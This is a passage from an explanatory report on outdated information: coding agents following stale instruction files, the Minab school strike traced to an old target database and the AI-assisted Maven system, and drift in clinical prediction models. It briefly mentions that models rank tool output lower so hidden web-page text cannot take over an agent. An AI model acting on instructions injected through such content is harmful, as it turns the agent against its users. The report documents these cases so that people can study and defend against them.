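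Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output lower so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. To reverse the ranking, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's settings telling agents to follow the existing code wherever it and the documentation disagree, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and every test passed.

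However, the agents could not determine that the file was the outdated source. If a team had just decided to replace print statements with logging, its file would also disagree with all its code, but the file would be correct. The added sentence would then make agents copy the old convention. It replaces one fixed assumption about which source is current with another, and the new assumption is safer only if files go out of date more often than code does. Asking agents to report conflicts is useful in either case because it lets a person decide.

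*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) found that real outdated instructions did less harm. The researchers took one outdated instruction from each of three active projects and gave agents small bugs to fix, with the instruction left unchanged, corrected or deleted. Across 732 runs, the agents fixed the bug nearly every time in all three conditions.

One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, which should have produced an obvious error, but the agents had piped the output through a second program to shorten it. That program finished normally, so the whole command counted as a success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair ran no tests. The agents usually noticed this from the printed output and tried again. As a result, Sonnet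 made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct instruction, an increase of a third. Deleting the outdated instruction did not reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

Agents followed the second instruction, a procedure for adding a component, in about two-thirds of runs. They never went to the outdated location given in the third, because their tasks didn't require it. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no extra cost in either case.

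The two experiments differ mainly in whether the project itself could show that the instruction was out of date. An agent that looks for an old folder will find out whether it still exists. But print statements still work, so an agent can follow the outdated convention to the end without getting an error.

None of the agents in the 732 runs corrected the instruction file, even when they noticed that other parts were out of date. Every later session therefore starts from the same wrong line. Skills have the same weakness, and Jiang and colleagues found few methods for detecting outdated ones in advance. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) has since proposed a monitor that identifies which of a skill's assumptions about its surroundings no longer hold. Other systems repair a skill after it fails, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a skill that goes out of date silently may leave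 no error log for them to work from.

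## What role did outdated data play in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces had probably hit the school by mistake, using data that still described the building as part of a naval base. Unlike most of the stale sources in earlier sections, the targeting system gave a warning that its data was old, according to anonymous officials, who said commanders went ahead anyway.

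The Pentagon has not published its findings. Apart from satellite images and video, most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, often through one news outlet's summary of another's report.

### From naval compound to school

The school shared a block with an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the base's compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a republished CNN report. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the dividing wall to 2015 and says a play area was visible from 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, says the walls were blue and pink and the school had been online for years. In December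 2025, images showed dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

The military label had therefore been out of date for about ten years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the database of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East. Two sources who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that CENTCOM officers worked out the strike coordinates from the DIA's outdated information. Early accounts differed on the label. One person told the Post that the building was listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the area.

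President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. A video authenticated by the research group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk missile landing next to the school. ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, an NPR report on Michigan Public's website (2026) gave at least 165. Citing Iranian state media, the Post reported at least 175 dead, and CNN reported 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. But in November the Iranian state channel Press TV gave 168 as the total in *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’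 held in Tehran* (2026). Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children, or the reverse.

### An entry that nobody corrected

The outdated database entry is the best-supported part of the account because anyone can compare the reported label with satellite images, although the label itself is known only through officials. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

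The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the building had been separate from the base for at least three years and the play area was already visible. The label was older than the imagery, so newer imagery might not have helped unless someone had checked the label against it.

### A correction in the wrong place

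An intelligence analyst apparently noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who relied on that database. Bloomberg later reported the same note, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine also mentions the analyst's concerns and complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). His letter relies on public reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the note, which remains unpublished.

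This failure differs from that of the agent memory stores described earlier, which held both the old and new versions of a fact and returned the wrong one. Here the two versions were in separate systems, so better ranking of the target database's entries could not have turned up a note the database didn't contain.

### Warnings that did not stop the strike

In July, three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of the target data. The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts warned officials that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN's sources, quoted in Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Cohen's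 later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says two of the sources attributed the commanders' decision to "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources said the decision directly contributed to the strike.

That account rests entirely on people CNN did not name. The Defense Department told CNN only that the investigation was continuing.

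The analyst's note described what had changed, whereas an alert about age shows only that nobody has checked an entry recently. Someone who saw only the alert would still have had to examine the site, and even that might not have led to a correction, since earlier reviews had left the entry as it was.

The alerts may also have been too common to be of much use. CNN's sources described the target database overall as badly out of date, and analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, analysts could not have used it to tell which one was a school. The number of entries with warnings is not public.

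Still, if the sources are right, the system detected that its data was old, but its alerts did not block the strike or force anyone to act, whatever the rules said about who could override them. Claude Code had a similar weakness in Xu and Wu's experiment, where it usually reported the conflict but followed the file anyway. An enforced check would have kept each old entry off the strike list until someone had re-verified it. It would also have left fewer targets for the first day, which is presumably why commanders in a hurry did not want one.

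The military can check the intelligence behind a target through a process called target vetting, but The Decoder describes this step as optional and says it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it. Another safeguard, CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site, according to a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

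The Minab strike shows that a warning can exist and make no difference, but not how often that happens. Reporters learned about these alerts because the strike hit a school, and nobody has published how many other targets were flagged or how many of those had accurate labels.

### What did Maven do?

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that the military also used Maven in Iran to match targets with the units best placed to strike them and to draft plans of attack. The Post's anonymous sources also said that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by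 importance. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

It is less clear whether Maven chose the school. Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. But a former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the building was not already on a list. Maven could have recommended a building that was already on a list. If it drew on the DIA's database, its recommendation was not independent evidence that the building was military, because it would have repeated any error in the database. Just Security warns that if Maven used the old labels without checking them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

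Officials' accounts of AI's role have changed over time. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view a week later. By September, officials involved in the internal review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

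These accounts are easier to reconcile than they appear from the headlines, because a system can fail to catch an error that it did not introduce. The missing flag is harder to explain given CNN's report of built-in alerts. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the target database and Maven did not pass them on. Or "Maven" and "the target-development platform" may be partly the same thing, since a former defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that agencies build target databases on Maven. If so, at least one of the accounts is incomplete.

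Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that the check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that its absence caused the strike. If the reports are accurate, some users thought the software was checking for stale data, while Palantir considered that someone else's job.

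There is even less evidence about Claude, the Anthropic language model that partly powered the US version of Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Anthropic declined to comment to the Post. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, which would still leave open how much that person relied on the software.

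### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed two stages of a standard damage review, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In March it opened a formal investigation under an officer from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a report in April, but CENTCOM held on to it. According to Cohen's sources, by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official disputed that this was a lapse and told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

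Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon for its findings. Kaine's letter gave it until 14 August to explain, among other things, why the school stayed on the target list for years. Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Most recently, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported on 6 December that a lawsuit had been filed, though other outlets do not appear to have confirmed it.

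### Would the strike have happened without AI?

The replacement test used earlier for maps and documents helps separate the two suspected causes. If the database had been correct and everything else had stayed the same, CENTCOM would probably have had no reason to aim at the building, and Maven would have had no military label to work from. So if the preliminary finding holds up, there is a strong case that outdated data was a cause of the strike.

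It is much harder to guess what would have happened if the database had been just as old but the military had not used Maven. The same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. But analysts working by hand might have prepared fewer targets and spent hours on each, and one of them might have noticed a playground. Or commanders might have demanded the same number of targets and approved the old list without reading it.

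To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need to know when the building entered the strike list, whether the people using Maven could see the alerts, and how long anyone spent reviewing the entry. The unpublished report may contain some of this. Even a full account of Minab would not show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common, because that requires comparing error rates across many strikes with and without AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it only copied existing military tasks. Lewis said that militaries cannot tell whether their AI tools make things better or worse unless they assess the results of operations that use them.

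## How do hospitals notice that a prediction model has gone out of date?

Hospitals can make the kind of assessment Lewis asked for more easily than armies can, because they record what happens to each patient. Many use a *clinical prediction model*, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome, such as dying after surgery. Staff can later compare the estimates with the outcomes.

The formula summarises data from earlier patients. For example, *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) prints the full equation for T-MACS, a decision aid for chest pain in Greater Manchester's emergency departments. Every patient starts with an estimated risk of about 0.8%, and warning signs raise it. Signs of poor blood flow on a heart tracing alone bring it to about 4.5%. A patient whose estimate is below 2% counts as "very low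 risk" and may be able to go home.

The model's baseline and the weight it gives each sign come from past patients, so its estimate for a new patient works as a prior built into the model. The estimate describes how similar people fared before, and it becomes outdated when similar people start to fare differently.

A model can be out of date on its first day of use. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model built from five years of records during which an outcome became steadily more common. The model fits the middle of that period, so it is about two and a half years out of date at launch.

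### Right order, wrong risks

A model's *discrimination* is its ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the *c-statistic*, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 4% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients, about 40 of them will die. *Calibration drift* is the loss of that agreement over time.

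A model can still rank patients correctly when its calibration is wrong. If better care halves everybody's risk, three patients with predicted risks of 2%, 4% and 12% now have true risks of 1%, 2% and 6%. They are still in the right order, so the c-statistic barely changes, but every estimate is twice what it should be. This matters when a decision depends on a cut-off. In T-MACS, a patient whose true risk had fallen to 1.5% would stay in hospital if the model still estimated it at 3%.

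Statisticians mainly check calibration by comparing the total number of predicted outcomes with the number observed, and by calculating a *calibration slope*, which shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, for example close to 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome.

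### EuroSCORE

The best-known case of calibration drift involves EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. Its developers built it in 1999 from data on 14,781 patients in eight European countries, and they published a revised formula, the logistic EuroSCORE, in 2003.

Surgeons in England and Wales recorded 317,292 heart operations between April 2001 and March 2011. Over that time, the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average risk of death predicted by the logistic EuroSCORE model rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Actual deaths fell from about three-quarters of the predicted number to 37%. The c-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone who checked only the ranking would have thought the model was fine.

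The gap arose because patients were getting older and their operations more complex, which raised the predictions, and because the formula could not reflect improvements in care. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of UK operations from 2002 to 2016, found the same pattern within a single age group. The average predicted risk for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while their death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

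An outdated risk model can also hide bad care, because hospitals use these predictions to judge their own results. By 2011, a hospital with twice the typical death rate for its patients would still have had about a quarter fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012, but it also overpredicts deaths, at least in the Netherlands. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) checked it against 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Quarterly deaths were between 50% and 95% of the number predicted, and the quarterly c-statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.89.

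Van Dijk and colleagues found no substantial change in EuroSCORE II's performance over the seven years, so their results don't show that it had also gone out of date. It may never have suited Dutch patients. In a Latin American hospital 2,600 metres above sea level, it was wrong in the other direction, predicting too few deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (2026) reports 117 deaths among 1,486 patients there, 2.5 times as many as predicted. This happened in every year from 2019 to 2025, with no significant trend. Telling whether a model is out of date or in the wrong place takes a series of calibration results over time, because a single poor result could mean either.

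Machine-learning models drift as well. The thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared several kinds of model that predict kidney injury and death in hospital patients. Calibration worsened in all of them, and they increasingly overestimated risk as the outcomes became rarer. Ordinary regression models needed checking more often than the machine-learning ones.

### How many patients it takes

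Suppose a model predicts that 4% of patients will die, and the true rate has fallen to 2%. How soon could a hospital tell? Some months have fewer deaths by luck alone, so the hospital has to compare the gap with the ordinary variation in the count. If the model were right, the number of deaths among n patients would have a standard deviation of

√(n × 0.04 × 0.96)

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Typical deaths at 2% | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
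|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 12 | 6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

A hospital with 1,000 such patients a month typically sees a gap of 3.2 standard deviations in the first month, which is very unlikely to be luck. A hospital with 100 a month sees a gap of 1.0, which often occurs by chance, and it needs ten months to gather equally strong evidence. By then, about 1,000 patients have received the wrong estimate in either hospital.

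Real checks often need more data than this. Van Dijk and colleagues, who could draw on a whole country's operations, used three-month periods so that each would include about 100 deaths, a common minimum for a reliable test. A single hospital with 100 patients a month and a 2% death rate would need more than four years to reach 100 deaths.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a process has changed, and hospitals can use them on a model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) describes the method. It separates *common-cause variation*, the ordinary ups and downs, from *special-cause variation*, which has a specific source that somebody should find. In the example above it would work like this:

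1. The hospital plots the number of deaths each month.
2. It draws limits around the predicted number, usually three standard deviations either side. For 1,000 patients, they are at about 21 and 59 deaths.
3. If a month's count falls outside the limits, the chart raises an alarm.
4. Clinicians, statisticians and the model's developers look for the cause and decide whether to correct the model.

At a true rate of 2%, each month's figure has roughly a 64% chance of falling below the lower limit, so the large hospital would probably get its alarm within two months. If nothing had changed, one model would set off a false alarm about once in thirty years, so a hospital with 100 models would get about three a year. Narrower limits would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

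The same chart can't detect a fall in deaths at the small hospital. Three standard deviations below four deaths is a negative number, so even a month with no deaths would not trigger it.

A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart gets around this by carrying evidence over from one patient to the next. To detect a fall in the death rate from 4% to 2%, the software keeps a running total that starts at zero and can't go below it. Each survivor adds 0.02 and each death subtracts 0.69. These changes are the logarithms of each outcome's probability at a 2% death rate divided by its probability at 4%. Deaths keep pulling the total back towards zero while the true rate is 4%, but the total climbs once the rate falls to 2%.

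With the alarm set at a total of 5, the small hospital would detect the fall after about seven months on average and have a false alarm about once in twenty years. But somebody has to decide in advance what size of change to look for, and a fall to 3% would take much longer to detect.

### Sliding and adaptive windows

Hospitals can also recalculate calibration over a *sliding window* of the most recent patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients, describes the trade-off in choosing the window's length: a short window follows rapid change but may contain too few patients, while a long one lags behind. The developers chose a window of 2,000 patients.

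In the running example, a 2,000-patient window reacts more slowly than a one-month window to the fall in the large hospital, but it eventually gives stronger evidence. One month after the fall, half the patients in the longer window are still from before it, so the typical gap is only 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for the latest month alone. A month later, all the patients in the longer window are from after the fall and the gap is 4.6.

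An *adaptive window* changes its own length. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system that uses one, which Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues built to alert technical staff when a model's performance slips. As each outcome arrives, the software slightly adjusts a calibration curve, which relates predicted risks to recent patients' actual outcomes. The distance between the prediction and the curve is the model's current error.

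The software keeps a list of these errors and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts have similar averages, it keeps the whole list, and as the list grows, the software can detect smaller changes. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The remaining errors come mostly from patients who arrived after the change, so those patients' data is well suited to correcting the model.

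The system was highly accurate in various tests on simulated data, where the researchers knew when the drift had begun, and it also detected drift in case studies. But it is designed to detect miscalibration that is getting worse. In the Latin American hospital, EuroSCORE II was badly wrong every year without a trend, so a detector of this kind might have missed the problem. A hospital therefore needs to check the model against its own patients at the start, as well as monitor it for later changes.

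### What happened to four models in use

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. All four had passed their tests beforehand, and nobody changed the models or their cut-offs during the study. Each set of three figures in the table below gives the results before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

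| What the system predicts | c-statistic | Calibration slope | Time until the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

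In the first two systems, the ranking barely changed in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. The fourth system is a partial exception because its ranking began to worsen early and worsened more than any other system's.

Kopanitsa also looked for factors associated with the loss of calibration. The loss was most closely linked to *missingness*, the share of expected inputs that were blank when the model ran, and to delays in the data. In the first two systems, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. Changes in the patients' age and other characteristics had little connection with the loss of calibration.

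Late data is a different fault from EuroSCORE's. A model whose inputs arrive late may have good weights, in which case new weights would not fix the problem. The evidence is also limited to correlations from four anonymous systems in one organisation. These could have another cause, such as a reorganised ward that both delayed the data and changed patients' outcomes.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) examines "fairness drift", in which a model's performance changes more for some groups of patients than for others. The researchers trained surgical-risk models on operations from 2013 and monitored their predictions of death, readmission and pneumonia through 2023. They monitored and updated the models for all patients together, because that is current practice. Monitoring all patients together can miss a model that overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in another, since the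 errors cancel out.

### Outcomes that arrive late

All of these methods depend on data about patient outcomes, which arrive late. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the outcomes for January's patients aren't complete until early March. In the clinics that Kopanitsa studied, doctors could take eight weeks to confirm a diagnosis, and the model kept producing estimates in the meantime.

An analyst who counted only the patients whose outcomes were already known would overestimate the death rate, because a patient who dies on the third day has a known outcome that day, while a survivor doesn't have one until day 30. The overestimate could hide the kind of improvement that made EuroSCORE obsolete.

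### Predictions that change the outcome

Hospitals use these models to help prevent patients from getting worse, which makes the models harder to check. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of getting worse. Nurses watch them more closely, doctors treat them earlier, and only 10 get worse instead of 20. On a control chart, the model now appears to predict twice as many cases as it should, just as an outdated model could.

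Reynard and colleagues point out that introducing T-MACS could worsen its performance, because using it changes the relationship between the warning signs and the outcome. If the hospital then corrects the model using those 100 patients, the new version will rate similar patients as lower risk, and staff may stop giving them the attention that kept them well.

The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. Kopanitsa's sepsis system sends alerts to doctors, and a patient counts as having sepsis when a doctor diagnoses it. If an alert makes a doctor more likely to consider and record sepsis, some predictions will come true partly because the model made them. A hospital could measure both effects by hiding the score for a random group of patients, but that is hard to justify if staff believe the score saves lives.

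### Monitoring the inputs instead

Outcomes take time to appear and can be distorted, so many monitoring systems check a model's inputs instead. They compare recent patients' ages, test results or scans with those in the original data and raise an alarm when the difference is large. These comparisons give immediate results, but a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less accurate.

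The Dutch heart operations are an example of a harmless change. Between 2013 and 2019, the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%, and urgent ones took their place. An input monitor would have raised an alarm. But EuroSCORE II already includes urgency as a factor, and the model performed about as well as before.

Input monitoring can also miss a real loss of accuracy. In the running example, deaths might have halved because surgeons adopted a better technique, with no change in the patients. The model's inputs would then have stayed the same, but its predictions would have been wrong by a factor of two. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) makes the general point that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters to patients.

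Kopanitsa's results suggest that staff can use blank and delayed inputs to decide where to look first, then check outcomes to see whether the model has become less accurate. These inputs are visible immediately, and they became more common before or alongside the loss of calibration.

Few hospitals seem to do all this. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* reports that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise for routine monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) lists many methods for detecting drift, including CUSUM charts, but only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

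### The alert that stopped firing

Hospital computers also run simpler rules that send doctors reminders, and these can fail even when patients and treatments haven't changed. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One rule concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can damage the thyroid. If a patient had taken it for at least a year with no thyroid test in the past year, the computer suggested one. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which kept looking for code 40.

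The code change made no difference at first. Existing patients kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued, and new patients weren't due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as old patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them. In February 2013, the alert failed to appear for several test patients while Wright was demonstrating the system to other researchers. Staff fixed the rule the next day, more than three years after the code changed.

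To estimate how many alerts were lost, the researchers fitted a trend line to the daily number of alerts outside the faulty period, allowing for quieter weekends. The line predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the computer produced 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

The team then drew the same kind of graph for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out immediately. It had declined in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while the reminders for children of other ages carried on as usual. Somebody had apparently added conditions for sex and smoking status to the rule by accident and left both blank, so no child could meet them. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts. The official change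 log didn't record the edit, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

Counting works well for a sudden stop like this one. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six statistical methods on malfunctions in four decision-support systems, and every method found the known faults. The amiodarone alert is a harder case because it declined gradually. Wright and colleagues also used data from after the repair in their trend line, which a monitor at the time would not have had. A more sensitive check would have counted alerts separately for each drug code. By late 2010, the count for code 7099 should have been rising but would have been zero.

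Faults that produced too many alerts came to light much faster, because users can complain about alerts they see but not about ones that never appear. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears, and users complained at once. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computing. The sample was small and not representative, but 27 of the officers had experienced at least one malfunction. When asked how they found the faults, 24 mentioned reports from users, and only 6 mentioned reviewing reports on how the system was performing.

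## How is an outdated clinical model repaired?

Staff in Boston repaired the amiodarone alert by correcting one drug code. A prediction model whose predicted risks have drifted usually has no single wrong entry, so statisticians adjust its numbers. They can change one or two numbers that affect every patient's prediction, or recalculate the weight of every warning sign. They can also add new warning signs, replace the model with a new one, or stop using it. A bigger change can fix more kinds of error, but it needs more data from recent patients and is more likely to make the predictions worse.

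### Shifting every risk

The best-known method is logistic recalibration, which dates from 1958, according to Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. It works on the *logit* of a risk p, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Each old prediction becomes a new one through the formula

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

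The intercept, a, raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, which corrects a wrong average. The slope, b, widens or narrows the differences between patients, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions stay the same.

The smallest repair leaves b at 1 and changes only a. In the running example, the model predicts that 4% of patients will die and 2% do. If all patients were alike, the shift would be

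a = logit(0.02) − logit(0.04) ≈ −3.89 + 3.18 ≈ −0.71

This multiplies the odds by about 0.49. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which fall to about 0.12, a risk of about 11%. A predicted risk of 60% falls to about 42%. The shift roughly halves small risks but reduces large ones by a smaller proportion.

Patients' risks vary, which slightly changes the shift needed. Suppose nine in ten patients have a predicted risk of 2% and the rest have 22%, which still averages 4%. A shift of −0.71 would lower the average only to 2.1%, and reaching 2% takes about −0.77. In practice, software finds *a* by fitting the formula to recent patients until the predicted and observed totals match.

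### Changing the spread

A model can predict the right total number of deaths and still be wrong for patients at both ends of the risk scale. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) tested a model of death within six months of a brain injury on 822 patients from a European survey. The model predicted about the right number of deaths, so shifting the intercept would have achieved almost nothing. But the calibration slope was 1.25, because low-risk patients died less often than predicted and high-risk patients more often. Setting b to 1.25 and a to about 0.13 turns a predicted 10% into 7% and a predicted 60% into 65%.

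As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order. It therefore cannot improve a model that ranks patients badly.

When a treatment decision depends on a cut-off, errors near the cut-off do the most harm. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins for people with a ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke above 7.5%, and there is evidence that the accompanying calculator substantially overestimates risk. Mishra and colleagues therefore developed a version of recalibration that gives more weight to patients near the cut-off. This makes the values of a and b less certain, because patients further from the cut-off count for less.

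### When only one group has changed

Suppose the model gives each of 1,200 patients a 4% risk of death. Surgeons then improve the operation that 800 of them have, and the risk for those patients falls to 1%. The other 400 have a different operation and still face a 4% risk. There are now 8 deaths in the larger group and 16 in the smaller one, for a total of 24, or 2% of all the patients.

Shifting the intercept gives everyone a risk of 2%. The predicted total is now exactly right, but the estimate is twice the true risk for the 800 patients and half the true risk for the 400, whose estimates were correct before the repair. Changing the slope doesn't help either, because any two patients with the same old estimate still get the same new one. The model needs a separate weight for the type of operation.

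Updates to real models have left similar gaps. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, the study of veterans' surgery described earlier, the pneumonia model's accuracy had fallen further for Black patients than for White ones. Recalibrating the model for all patients together improved its accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap. It also improved calibration more for men than for women, probably because the data included about ten times as many operations on men. Updating the readmission model, however, brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to nearly its original size.

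### Re-estimating, extending or replacing the model

Statisticians can re-estimate a model's weights from recent patients if it already includes the type of operation; otherwise, they have to add the operation as a new predictor. In the brain-injury example, re-estimation gave more weight to age and to pupils that did not react to light, but it raised the c-statistic only from 0.84 to 0.85.

Building a new model takes more resources than any other repair, and it discards the evidence in the old one. The new model must also be tested from the start and may need a regulator's approval. Jenkins and colleagues therefore prefer updating the existing model.

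A hospital can also switch a model off while staff repair it. *Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis model that was temporarily out of use after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient repair

Re-estimating every weight always improves the fit to the patients used for the update, but some of that improvement comes from chance patterns that the next patients won't share. This is called *overfitting*. Vergouwe and colleagues guard against it with a series of statistical tests:

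1. Compare a fully re-estimated model with the original. If it doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with a version that only shifts the intercept. If it doesn't fit significantly better than that, use the shift.
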